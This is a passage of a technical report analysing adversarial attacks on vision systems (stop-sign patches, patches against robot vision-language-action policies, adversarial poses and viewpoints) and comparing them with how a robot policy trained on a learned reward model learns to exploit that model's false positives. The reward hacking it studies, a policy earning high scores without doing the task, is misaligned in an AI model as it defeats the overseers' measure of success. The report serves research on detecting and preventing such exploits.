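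In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found the same limit with patches on clothing. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red flower. When they put the picture on a signpost in the simulator, the car stopped as it would for a real sign. On one pedestrian's T-shirt, the pattern biased the detector towards stop signs, but the car did not stop in any of 10 runs. Splitting the pattern across two pedestrians made it larger, but it also failed when they stood still. The car stopped in up to half of the runs when the pedestrians walked alongside it, which kept them in view for longer.

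So the any-segment rule suits a system that keeps acting on one brief detection. A system that acts only when a detection lasts is harder to fool with a false sign but easier to fool by hiding a real one.

Exploiting a learned reward is more like making a detector see a sign that isn't there than like hiding a real one, because it depends on false positives. If the system gives the reward as soon as one frame looks like success, one misleading frame is enough. If the object has to appear to stay in place for several seconds, a gripper that only passes through a misleading position gets no reward, but one that can stop there may still get it.

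### Errors that frames share

The formulas assume that the outcome in each segment is independent of the one before. That is a strong assumption for a printed pattern, because the pattern and the network both stay the same throughout the approach.

Suppose a pattern works in 95 percent of segments on half of all cars and in 5 percent of segments on the other half. The average is again 50 percent, but a hiding attack now succeeds over five segments in 38.7 percent of approaches, compared with 3.1 percent under the independent formula. A false sign succeeds in 61.3 percent, compared with 96.9 percent under the formula. In the extreme case, the pattern always works on half of the cars and never on the others, and both attacks succeed exactly half the time however many segments there are. Combining more frames removes errors that vary from frame to frame, but not errors that all the frames share.

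The two combinations that worked in every run on the commercial cars are consistent with this. If each run had five independent segments, x would have to be about 0.95 for an attack to have even a 50 percent chance of succeeding in all three runs. A pattern that happened to exploit a stable error in one car's network would easily succeed in all three, while the average over all 30 combinations stayed low. Expectation over transformation also makes the segments less independent, because it searches for a pattern that produces the same error in many views.

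An attack's success rate also varies between real segments, which makes hiding harder. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a false stop sign fooled a detector in every frame from less than 10 metres away, but in only 17 percent of frames at 25 to 30 metres. The average over six distance bands was 64 percent. If a hiding attack had the same rates and the bands were independent, it would have about a 2 percent chance of working in all six, compared with about 7 percent if the rate were 64 percent in every band. Because hiding must work in every segment, its overall chance of success can't exceed its chance in the weakest one, whereas a false sign needs to work in only one segment and so is at least as likely to succeed overall as in its best segment.

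For a robot's reward model, whether errors are shared across frames or vary between them matters more than the exact formula. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, so scoring several frames should remove many of the mistakes it causes. But a model that confuses the upper drawer with the middle one is likely to do so in every frame, in which case a longer video would not help.

### Patches against robot policies

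By 2026, researchers were attacking robots as well as cars. Most of the robot attacks targeted vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into movements. In these experiments, an outsider puts a pattern in front of the camera to fool the policy. None of them attacks a reward, but they show how far a visual error can carry through a whole sequence of physical actions.

Any new object in the scene may distract a policy, so a fair test compares the optimized patch with an ordinary or random one. Three studies made this comparison in simulation. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, optimized patches with white-box access to one policy and then used them unchanged against four others. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes a black-box attack designed to make the robot perform a particular action. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch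 Removal*, pasted a digital patch at a fixed place in the camera images. The figures below are task success rates, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Test in simulation | No patch | Ordinary or random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, white-box policy | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5–35.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, four unseen policies | 93–99% | 76–92% | 24–50% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, black-box | 76.5% | 60.5% | 20.7% |
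| Wu and colleagues, long tasks | 91% | 80% | 9% |
| Wu and colleagues, tasks with varied goals | 94% | 95% | 20% |

Optimization clearly adds to the effect in every row, but some of the results look less impressive next to their controls. In the first row, a patch of random colours already accounts for more than half of the loss.

The transfer to four unseen policies is a better result than the one on the commercial cars, though the conditions were easier. Liu and colleagues laid a patch 25 centimetres wide beneath an object that the robot had to handle. When they moved the patch to other parts of the table, the policies completed between 50 and 91 percent of tasks. When they put it under the second object in two-object tasks, the policies succeeded in only 17 of 600 episodes. In nearly nine out of ten failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. The patch therefore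 mainly disrupted the robot's actions near it.

There is less evidence from physical robots. The largest set of trials is in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The attacker has partial access to the model, sees only the beginning of a task and then uses one fixed patch. With the patch printed as an 18-centimetre square and facing the camera, a real arm's success rate fell from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on another, over 50 trials per condition. The researchers compared this with no patch, not with a random one, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the pattern itself.

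Making a robot do something specific is harder than making it fail. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, the attacker tried to make a real robot arm pick up a watch when its instructions were to pick up a toy bee. A printed patch on the wall achieved this in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an earlier method. Without a patch, the arm picked up the bee every time. A random patch would be unlikely to do this, since distraction alone would not often send the arm to the watch.

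*Hidden in Plain Sight* also describes a demonstration on a real robot arm putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when a printed patch came into view, resumed when the patch was gone and stopped again when it returned. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, but it doesn't give a success rate.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, studied the attacker with the least access, who could observe only the model's outputs and used a small textured ball. In simulation, the ball reduced average success by 31.2 to 39.9 percent across two models and 13 tasks, and it caused a considerable decline even when only one camera could see it. They report that 81 to 82 percent of the effect carried over to a real two-armed robot.

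A test on a real robot doesn't always test a physical attack. In *PASA-KV* (2026), a real arm failed all 10 attempts at each of three tasks, but the patch was digitally overlaid on the image from its head camera, so printing, lighting and changes of angle could not weaken it. Liu and colleagues printed their patches and found that they disrupted a real robot, but the main text of their paper doesn't give figures for how much.

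Unlike the car, these policies have no vote or memory to correct a bad frame. They act on what the camera shows, and each action changes what it shows next. Wu and colleagues measured how much damage this does by letting the patch influence the robot for about two seconds of movement, then removing it and letting the policy continue the task with clean images. On long tasks, the robot then succeeded in only 36.2 percent of episodes, compared with 95.7 percent after a random patch.

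To test whether larger errors explained the difference, Wu and colleagues also gave the robot random errors of the same size as those the patch caused. It recovered in 89.9 percent of episodes, and in 87 percent when the errors all pushed in one constant direction. The optimized patch's errors were unusually consistent in direction. On a scale where 1 means successive errors point the same way and 0 means their directions are unrelated, they averaged 0.81, compared with 0.37 for the random patch. This is direct evidence against treating successive frames as independent, but the constant-direction test shows that consistency alone does not explain the failures. Wu and colleagues did not identify what does. The tasks remained physically possible, since no object left the workspace, and every failed episode ended because the robot ran out of time.

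## The robot's training problem in the same form

In the robot experiments above, an attacker fooled the policy. A policy that trains on a learned reward is in the attacker's position, with the reward model as its target, and its training problem has nearly the same mathematical form as expectation over transformation (EOT). The derivation below and the numerical examples in the rest of this section are original to this report.

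### Two objectives side by side

A policy maximizes the discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γᵗ rₜ. In the main *CriticHack* experiments of Luo and colleagues, the reward arrives only at the end of an episode. Each drawer episode has 75 decisions, and the policy receives the reward model's score after the last one. All episodes have the same length, so the discount is a constant, and maximizing the sum means maximizing the expected final score.

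Let s be the state the policy reaches, or the whole sequence of states if the reward model scores video. Let v be the viewing conditions, so that v(s) is what the camera records, and let R be the reward model's score for that recording. The two objectives are:

EOT: maximize E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T

Policy: maximize E[R(v(s))], with s drawn from S(π) and v drawn from V

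S(π) is the distribution of states that the policy π reaches, and V is the distribution of viewing conditions during training.

The match is closest for a policy that carries out one fixed plan of movements, a. Actuation noise n turns the plan into a state f(a, n), and the camera turns that state into an image. If we treat both steps as a single random transformation, t(a) = v(f(a, n)), the policy's objective becomes

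maximize E[R(t(a))]

Some systems even use the same logarithm as EOT. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, describe a software package for training real robots. One of its options is a classifier that estimates the probability of success from images, with the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The objective is then

maximize E[log P(success | t(a))]

This is the first term of EOT, with a movement plan in place of the texture and "success" as the target class. *SERL* notes that training may lead the robot to "adversarial" states that fool the classifier.

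Unlike a fixed plan or a sticker on a road sign, a real policy sees the scene and can adjust. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to SERL called HIL-SERL, whose policies choose a new action ten times a second. (Jianlan Luo, who led both projects, is not the Luo who led *CriticHack*.) If the arm drifts, later commands can bring it back, so some of the noise cancels out before the final score.

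The objectives also differ in whether they require an error. An EOT attacker picks a target class that is wrong, whereas the policy's objective depends only on the score. A drawer that only looks open is worth as much as an open one if both score the same. The policy may therefore learn either to exploit the reward or to do the task, depending on which scores higher and which it finds first.

### Where the two problems differ

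An attacker designing even a small texture, 100 by 100 pixels in three colours, can set 30,000 values. In most HIL-SERL tasks with one arm, a command has six values, for movement along three axes and rotation about them, and sometimes a choice to open or close the gripper. In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) train a simulated arm with only four values: three for the gripper's position and one for its fingers. Objects in the scene add more coordinates, especially if they bend, like a cable, but the robot can't set these freely because it has to push or carry each object into place. The policy network may have far more adjustable parameters, 251.7 million in *CriticHack*, but they affect the score only through the robot's movements.

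Changing only a few coordinates may still be enough to fool a model. Li, Schmidt and Kolter fooled a classifier with a camera-lens sticker that had at most ten blurred dots, defined by roughly fifty values. Researchers have also fooled classifiers just by turning an object to an unusual angle.

EOT also relies on the classifier's gradient, whereas a policy has to manage without the reward model's. Let π(τ) be the probability that the policy produces an episode τ, and R(τ) the score of that episode. Policy-gradient methods rely on the identity

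∇E[R(τ)] = E[R(τ) · ∇ log π(τ)]

The gradient on the right involves only the policy's probabilities. The reward model contributes a single number per episode, so it can be a black box. Learning is slower that way, but having few coordinates partly compensates. An attacker estimating a gradient by changing one value at a time would need 30,001 queries for the texture above, but only seven for six coordinates.

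HIL-SERL gets around the missing gradient in another way, by training a second network to predict future reward from observations and actions and then adjusting the policy to raise that prediction. The second network resembles the surrogate models that attackers built for commercial cars, except that it is trained on the reward model's own scores. The nut-assembly policy in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* also found false positives using only its reward model's scores.

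EOT's penalty on visible change has no counterpart in the policy's objective, so an exploit can look as strange as it likes. Some training methods do add a penalty, but on changes in behaviour:

maximize E[R(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial policy, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's distribution of episodes has moved from the initial one. Luo and colleagues use the best solution to predict the results of training. It multiplies the initial probability of each episode by exp(R(τ)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that 1 percent of the initial policy's episodes are exploits that score 0.9 and the rest are failures that score 0.1. With β = 0.2, the exploits' share rises to 36 percent. With β = 0.1, it rises to 97 percent. The penalty thus limits the spread of an exploit that the initial policy already produces, however odd the exploit looks.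 In theory, it also rules out anything that the initial policy never does, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Luo and colleagues note, however, that fine-tuning the full network also creates new behaviour in practice.

Repetition makes up for some of a policy's handicaps. If a fixed policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an exploit by accident in any episode, it has a 99.4 percent chance of finding one at least once in the 5,040 episodes of a *CriticHack* training run. At 1 in 10,000 the chance is 40 percent, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 5 percent. Learning can improve these odds if a near miss earns a slightly higher score, because the policy then moves towards the exploit, but when the error has sharp edges, a near miss scores no higher. On the physical robots in HIL-SERL, tasks with a classifier reward took between 18,000 and 108,000 time steps of training, or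 half an hour to three hours of movement at ten steps a second.

Finally, to earn full reward, an exploit has to work only under the viewing conditions of training, whereas a sticker on a road sign must fool any car that passes. In *CriticHack*, a single camera supplies all the images for the reward model, and in HIL-SERL, the classifiers for inserting a USB plug and for passing an object between two arms each use one side camera. A simulator may not even add sensor noise. When Luo and colleagues rescored 32 stored episodes with a second software installation, every score was exactly the same. V is then close to a single point, so with respect to camera conditions, the policy's problem is more like the single-image attack than EOT.

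In HIL-SERL, the classifier for the memory card insertion task gets images only from two wrist cameras, so the policy moves the cameras whenever it moves the gripper. The policy has to handle more views than it would with a fixed camera, but it also has some control over which view the classifier gets.

### What "constrained" means for a robot

People and physics limit a robot in different ways. On the human side, Gilmer and colleagues use "action space" for the set of inputs available to an attacker. Between invisible changes and complete freedom, they distinguish three cases, in which the attacker must keep the content of a given input recognizable, submit something that looks real, or include certain content. They treat physical limits separately. For example, they class a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition as unconstrained, even though the thief has to build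 a physical mask or model to show the phone.

A policy that trains unattended is also unconstrained. If someone watches the videos and discards any that look odd, the policy must produce episodes that look real. That check would catch a gripper waving in front of the lens, but a hurried viewer might well miss a robot neatly opening the wrong drawer.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives more exact terms for the physical limits. The paper is about malware classifiers, which convert a program into a list of numbers called features. An attacker can't edit the features directly and has to change the program, which must still run. The programs make up the *problem space*, and the lists of numbers make up the *feature space*. For a robot, the problem space contains physical scenes and the feature space contains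 camera images. The paper lists four constraints on problem-space attacks, which carry over to robots as follows.

| Constraint | Malware author | Robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Changes that leave a working program | Movements, which lead only to reachable states |
| Preserved semantics | The program must still do its harm | None, since the policy may complete the task or fail |
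| Plausibility | The program should look ordinary to an analyst | None, unless a person checks the episodes |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The attack must survive steps such as removing unused code | The exploit must survive cropping, resizing and the choice of video frames |

The last constraint is weaker for a policy than it looks. HIL-SERL crops its camera images and shrinks them to 128 by 128 pixels, which would remove many fine patterns. But it does this in the same way throughout training, so any exploit that earns reward has already survived these steps.

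Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the classifier. If a reward model scored every possible image correctly, no movement could exploit it. They also prove that if the attacker can produce *every* permitted change to the features, one that would fool the classifier is enough for an attack to exist. A robot falls far short of this condition, which a digital attacker meets by setting each pixel separately.

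A robot's inability to produce every image does not make it harmless, because it needs only one that shows a failed task and gets a high score. For almost any reward model, someone who controls the pixels could find an image that it scores wrongly, so finding one is weak evidence of risk in training. Searching only the images of states the robot can reach is a more useful test.

Physical changes also have side effects. If a policy moves the gripper to hide the gap between a cube and the table, the arm and its shadow move too. Pierazzi and colleagues call the equivalent changes in a program *side-effect features* and say these may help or harm the attack. With these complications, the best exploit can't be more effective than it would be with free control of the pixels, and it may be much less effective.

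An attack can succeed even under severe constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Android malware detection only adds code, which it takes from harmless apps. It evaded a leading classifier and a version hardened against attack, taking only a few minutes per app on average. However, they had full knowledge of the classifier, and a policy lacks such knowledge of its learned reward. A policy's search is closer to the approach they call *problem-driven*, which starts with random changes and learns from experience which ones work.

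### Combining several cameras

If an exploit works from only one camera, adding cameras is an obvious defence. How well this defence works depends on how the system combines the cameras' scores.

Suppose four cameras film the scene and the reward model gives each image a score between 0 and 1. The policy can reach an exploit that scores 0.99 from one camera and 0.01 from the other three. It can also reach a genuine partial result, such as a slightly open drawer, that scores 0.2 from all four. The last column of the table gives the number of cameras from which an exploit would have to score 0.99 to beat the partial result, if it scores 0.01 from the rest.

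| Combined score | Exploit | Honest partial result | Preferred | Cameras to fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.2 | Exploit | 1 |
| Mean | 0.255 | 0.2 | Exploit | 1 |
| Mean logarithm | −3.46 | −1.61 | Honest result | 3 |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.2 | Honest result | 4 |

With the mean, one very high score makes up for three very low ones. More cameras would help, since with six the exploit's mean falls to 0.17, below the honest result's. Picking one camera at random for each episode would not help, because the expected score equals the mean over all the cameras.

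The mean logarithm penalizes low scores much more heavily, as it does in EOT. When it is used as the reward, an exploit must fool most of the cameras to earn a high reward. That makes exploits harder to find, but any the policy finds will work from most angles.

Strict rules also penalize real successes when something blocks a camera. Suppose the robot completes the task and scores 0.9 from three cameras, but its arm hides the result from the fourth, which gives 0.01. The minimum is 0.01, so under that rule the policy would score higher by leaving the drawer slightly open. The mean logarithm is −1.23, which is still higher than for the partial result. If the arm blocks two cameras, the mean logarithm drops to −2.36, and the partial result scores higher.

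Ateş and colleagues trained a simulated robot to pick up a cube, using the mean score from six fixed cameras as its reward. They averaged the scores partly because the gripper or the cube can block any one camera. The six scores for the same moment differ substantially. The best policy succeeded in about 98 percent of tests according to a geometric check, so training on a mean does not always lead to exploitation. One camera may be less able to dominate the mean in this setup because the scores measure how well an image matches a description, not the probability of success.

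Averaging can correct ordinary mistakes. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a planning system that scores possible actions against a goal stated in words. Averaging the scores from two cameras corrected the weaker camera's error and kept all the stronger camera's correct choices. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) reports that its reward model was 83.9 percent accurate from a single view, and 92.8 percent accurate from several, at judging whether real tasks were complete. Neither comparison tests a policy trained on the combined score, where training can favor actions that exploit the weakest camera's errors.

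Another option is to give the model all the images at once. On four simulated tasks in *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), this reduced errors in estimated progress by 41 to 69 percent compared with averaging. Averaging sometimes barely helped. In one group of tests on picking up a cube, the mean error was 0.1071 with one camera and 0.1066 with an average of two. Two images together can show how far apart objects are, but that information may be lost once the model has reduced each image to a single score. Some of the gain may come from the position and geometry of each camera, which Tu and colleagues also gave their model. With joint processing, designers also have no simple rule for how many cameras an exploit would have to fool.

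### What actuation noise removes and what it selects

Noise in the robot's movements might also seem to offer protection. Suppose the reward model mistakes a failure for a success whenever the gripper ends up in a small region, and the policy aims for the centre of that region. The gripper's final position and orientation have six coordinates, each with independent, normally distributed noise. If the region extends one standard deviation either side of the centre in each coordinate, each coordinate has a 68.3 percent chance of falling inside. The gripper's chance of ending up in the region is therefore 0.683⁶, or about 10 percent.

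| Region extends either side by | One coordinate | Six coordinates (one arm) | Twelve coordinates (two arms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38.3% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 standard deviations | 95.4% | 75.6% | 57.2% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 98.4% | 96.8% |

Tripling the region's width in each direction takes the error from nearly useless to almost certain to work. If the exploit scores 1 inside the region and 0 outside, it averages 0.10 at one standard deviation, less than a genuine partial success that reliably scores 0.2. The exploit scores higher on average once the region reaches about 1.2 standard deviations. An error that needed a precision of a tenth of a standard deviation would work about once in four million attempts, so the policy would probably never discover it.

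This is a real argument that physical robots are safe from the most fragile errors. But the example assumes that all six coordinates matter equally, and often they don't. Moving an object slightly towards the camera may barely change the image. If only two coordinates matter, the chance at one standard deviation is 47 percent. The policy may also get several attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts per episode and is rewarded for the first hit, the 10 percent chance becomes 66 percent.

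Robots can be precise, too. A policy in *SERL* learned to insert a component into a circuit board, which takes sub-millimetre precision, and succeeded in all 100 trials. Contact with the board may have helped guide the part into place, and a gripper hovering in front of a camera would not have that help. Still, making a robot accurate enough for delicate work also makes it better at reaching narrow errors in a learned reward.

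Besides removing errors, noise steers the policy toward exploits that tolerate it, because the policy trains with the noise present. For example, one exploit might score 1 but need the gripper to stay within one standard deviation in each coordinate, while another scores only 0.6 but tolerates three. The first is better without noise, but with noise it averages 0.10 and the second averages 0.59, so training favours the second, which works almost every time.

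EOT produces robust attacks in the same way, which is why random transformations failed to defend classifiers. An EOT attacker has to include the randomness deliberately, but every score a policy receives already reflects the actuation noise. Both *SERL* and HIL-SERL strengthen the effect with a bonus for varied actions, which favours results that many slightly different actions can reach. *CriticHack* offers some evidence that such errors last. Its policies trained in simulation with deliberate randomness in their actions, and the mistakes they learned carried over to a physical arm without further training.

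A designer could add noise to eliminate wider errors in the reward model, but too much noise also makes the robot fail at the intended task. If inserting a plug requires staying within one standard deviation and an exploit works within three, the robot will succeed honestly 10 percent of the time and exploit the reward model 98 percent of the time. More noise would then make the exploit more attractive relative to inserting the plug. Random transformation defences face a similar trade-off.

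So noise should affect which kinds of error a policy learns to exploit. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a knocked-over stop sign still fools a car when the light, viewing angle or image size changes, but a subtle pattern must be designed carefully to do the same. Large rearrangements of a scene tend to be robust without any design, and they are also the changes a robot is best at making. Noise therefore protects against small patterns, but not against unfamiliar states or task confusion when the reward model is wrong over a wide enough region. For example, a robot that opens the upper drawer can be off by a centimetre and still leave it plainly open.

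## Fooling a network by movement alone

Any exploit a robot finds has to come from moving its own body and the objects around it, because it can't print a pattern. Researchers have tested whether movement alone can make a network fail, using simulated games between two agents and image classifiers shown familiar objects from unfamiliar angles.

### Winning by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could beat a trained policy just by moving around in front of it. They used games between simulated humanoid robots. In one, You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. Each player receives the positions of its opponent's joints as numbers, not camera images.

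Other researchers had already trained the victims for 680 to 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which a policy practises against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze a victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the victim's training. The adversary had no access to the victim's internals and received a reward only at the end of each game. Because a frozen victim is a fixed part of the adversary's environment, ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to train the adversary. A frozen reward model is likewise a fixed part of a robot's training environment.

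A normal blocker won 47 percent of games against the runner, while the adversary won 86 percent without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it.

In a control experiment, the researchers hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its observed joint positions with fixed values from the start of a typical game. The runner then won 99 percent of games against the same adversary. This shows that the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, because an adversary that physically blocked the way would also have stopped a runner that couldn't see it. But the runner did worse against a normal blocker when it couldn't see it, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent.

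Training must have found particular postures that confused the runner, because an opponent that moved at random and one that went limp each won less than 1 percent of games. This suggests that testing a reward model on random failures could miss the failures that a policy will find. The evidence is weaker in a penalty shootout called Kick and Defend, where random and limp opponents won as many as 30 to 50 percent of games.

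Restricting the adversary's movements made it less effective. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse still when both players had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the adversary then controlled only 15 of the values the victim observed, down from 24, though four-legged bodies may also be harder to topple.

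Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass to around 10 percent. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the improved runner. It won at least as often as the first one had, but by tripping the runner, which is a real way to block someone. If retraining a reward model worked as well, the policy would have to do the task to earn its reward.

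### A bystander across the road

The runner in those games has good reason to watch its opponent. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) studied a simulated robot whose task does not depend on the human it observes. The robot carries two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moves about on the far side of a road that neither can cross. The robot receives the exact positions of everything, including the human.

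Five robots trained alongside a human who took random steps, and three adversarial humans then trained against each robot. With the random human, all the robots scored close to the maximum of 6 points. The adversaries reduced some robots' average scores by up to 126 percent, which is possible because a time penalty can push the score below zero. Typically, the adversarial human loitered near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving. Some adversaries also lowered the scores of robots they had not trained against.

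The robots had rarely encountered a human at the edge of the map, because the human's random steps covered little of it. When Lim and Soh trained robots with a human who kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, the problem disappeared, and no robot averaged less than 5.27 points against any adversary. They do not say whether they trained new adversaries against these robots, which is how Gleave's group got around its own defence. Training can also cover a human's positions on a small map far more easily than the range of images a camera can produce.

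### Familiar objects in odd poses

Both of these victims were policies that received coordinates, and an image classifier is closer to a reward model that scores camera images. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) took detailed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, and changed only the six numbers that set each object's position and orientation in front of a simulated camera. An ImageNet classifier labelled 83 percent of ordinary views correctly, but at random positions and orientations it labelled the median object correctly only 3.09 percent of the time.

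The second figure is less alarming than it sounds because the random poses include buses floating upside down and objects so distant that they fill little of the picture. In a more informative test, the researchers started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one angle at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees.

To exploit a learned reward, a policy has to cause a particular error, so the targeted attack is the closest match. For each object, the attack took the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often in random poses and searched for a pose that would produce each one. The best search method changed each pose parameter slightly in turn and measured the effect on the classifier's output, so it needed no gradient from the classifier. It reached the target in a median of 92 percent of attempts, compared with 78 percent for random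 search. One attempt takes roughly 2,100 images, fewer than the 5,040 scored episodes in a *CriticHack* training run, although a policy has to learn a whole sequence of movements rather than six pose parameters.

Alcorn and colleagues also report that 99.9 percent of the misleading poses fooled a second classifier, AlexNet. This shows little, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67 percent of random poses of the same objects. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as the first classifier in only about a tenth of cases.

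Such poses also occur in real photographs. The researchers collected 150 internet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled and recreated the poses with their 3D models. The classifier also mislabelled 98.3 percent of the recreations of photographs that looked unusual. The researchers found more errors in their own videos of a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella. But they deliberately picked out failures, so these results don't show how often such failures would occur with a real camera.

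Training on odd poses helped much less than wider training had helped the box-carrying robots. It cut AlexNet's error rate on random poses to 6.7 percent for the objects used in training, but the rate was still 89.2 percent for new objects of the same kinds.

### Choosing the viewpoint

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, left the object where it was and moved the camera. Since nobody can put a real camera in exactly the right place, they searched for a whole distribution of viewpoints. With the symbols changed to fit those above, their objective is

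maximize E[J(f(G(c)), y)] + λ · H(q), with c drawn from q

Here c is the camera's position and orientation, G(c) is the image seen from c, and J measures how far the classifier's output f is from the correct label y. The entropy H(q) measures how spread out the distribution q is, and λ sets the weight given to the entropy.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) changes an object's texture while keeping the distribution of views fixed. ViewFool changes the distribution of views instead of the texture, much as a policy changes the distribution of states it reaches. Its entropy term acts like the bonus for varied actions in *SERL*. Its gradient comes from the identity that policy-gradient methods use, so the search needs only the classifier's outputs.

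How often a classifier fails depends heavily on which views count.

| Classifier test | Views | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Alcorn and colleagues, 30 simulated objects | Ordinary | 17% |
| Alcorn and colleagues, 30 simulated objects | Any rotation, wide range of distances | 97% |
| Dong and colleagues, 100 simulated objects | Ordinary | 19% |
| Dong and colleagues, 100 simulated objects | Random, within set limits | 54% |
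| Dong and colleagues, 100 simulated objects | Drawn from the optimized distribution | 89% |

The classifier failed over a wide range of camera angles. Adding the entropy term raised the standard deviation of the camera's horizontal angle from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, but lowered the share of views the classifier mislabelled only from 92 to 89 percent. A robot arm normally positions things far more accurately than that, so actuation noise would do little to protect a reward model that failed over a similar range.

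Dong and colleagues then tested eight real objects. They photographed each one with a phone, computed a misleading viewpoint, and filmed a video around that viewpoint. The classifier mislabelled between 81 and 100 percent of frames for seven of the objects, including a shoe, a keyboard and a pineapple. It labelled every frame of the eighth, an orange, correctly. An orange looks much the same from all sides, and Alcorn and colleagues also found that ball-like objects were much easier to recognize in any pose. The test was small, with only eight objects on white paper, but it is better physical evidence than a collection of known failures.

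None of the 40 classifiers they tested exceeded 50 percent accuracy on the simulated misleading views, although most reached 70 to 80 percent on ordinary ones. Classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes also did poorly on the misleading views. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* that training on such views did help several classifiers.

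### Vision-language models

Many robot reward models are now built on vision-language models, which have learned from far more varied images than these classifiers. Some vision-language models cope well with odd poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed models rotated objects and asked them to choose between two names for each. Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 97.7 percent of the time, close to the 98.9 percent people scored with unlimited time. GPT-4o scored 84.8 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But nobody had optimized the poses to fool these models, and choosing between two names is easier than naming an object unaided.

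Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, did optimize the poses, using generated images of objects in new positions. GPT-4o's accuracy at answering questions about the images fell from 75.4 to 50.3 percent, but random poses alone lowered it to 56.3 percent. The researchers also posed 12 real objects to match their generated images and filmed them. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, had recognized the objects in none of the generated images, but it recognized the real ones in 51.3 percent of frames, compared with 100 percent in normal poses, so about half of the effect carried over to real objects on camera.

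More recent work mostly tests models without attacking them. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna recognized a place every time from the original viewpoint, but only 31 percent of the time after the viewpoint moved by 45 degrees or more. Guessing would give 25 percent. When the wrong answers were further from the right one, its score rose to 55 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 39 to 85 percent. Current models therefore seem to struggle most with fine spatial distinctions, which a reward model often has to make.

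For instance, a robot might have to turn a valve by 90 degrees. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models were 84.2 percent accurate at recognizing that an object had rotated. On two tests of how far it had rotated, they averaged 37 and 39 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing, while people scored around 90 percent. A reward model with the same weakness might give the robot full reward for turning the valve by the wrong amount.

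A model with high average accuracy can also fail completely on one orientation. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports tests with eye-chart symbols. In its fast mode, Claude read 98.7 percent of symbols correctly on charts with mixed orientations, but none on a chart where every symbol pointed up.

Changing the positions of objects can also cause robot policies built on such models to fail. In *Eva-VLA* (2025), optimized position changes raised one policy's failure rate to 88 percent. The policies tested normally failed between 4 and 23.5 percent of the time. Some of the new positions may simply have made the objects harder to handle.

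### From wrong labels to rewards that are too high

These experiments show that an attacker can fool an image classifier without a printed pattern or access to the classifier's gradients. Changing the six numbers that describe an object's position and orientation is enough, and a robot holding the object can change all six within its reach.

A physical robot may not be able to search for long enough to find movements that fool a network. At ten movements a second, the 20 million steps that Gleave's adversaries trained for would take 23 days without a break. The longest HIL-SERL run on a physical robot had 108,000 steps. The pose searches were much shorter, but each query needed only one image, whereas a robot may have to complete a whole episode to get one score. Training in simulation largely removes this limit.

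The larger gap is that a policy can exploit only scores that are too high, while most of the pose experiments count any wrong label as a failure. In ViewFool's test, for example, the attack succeeded when the classifier labeled a school bus a harmonica. An adversary in a game also benefits from almost anything that makes its victim play badly. But a policy would gain nothing from a reward model that scored every unfamiliar view low, even though such a model would do badly on most of these tests.

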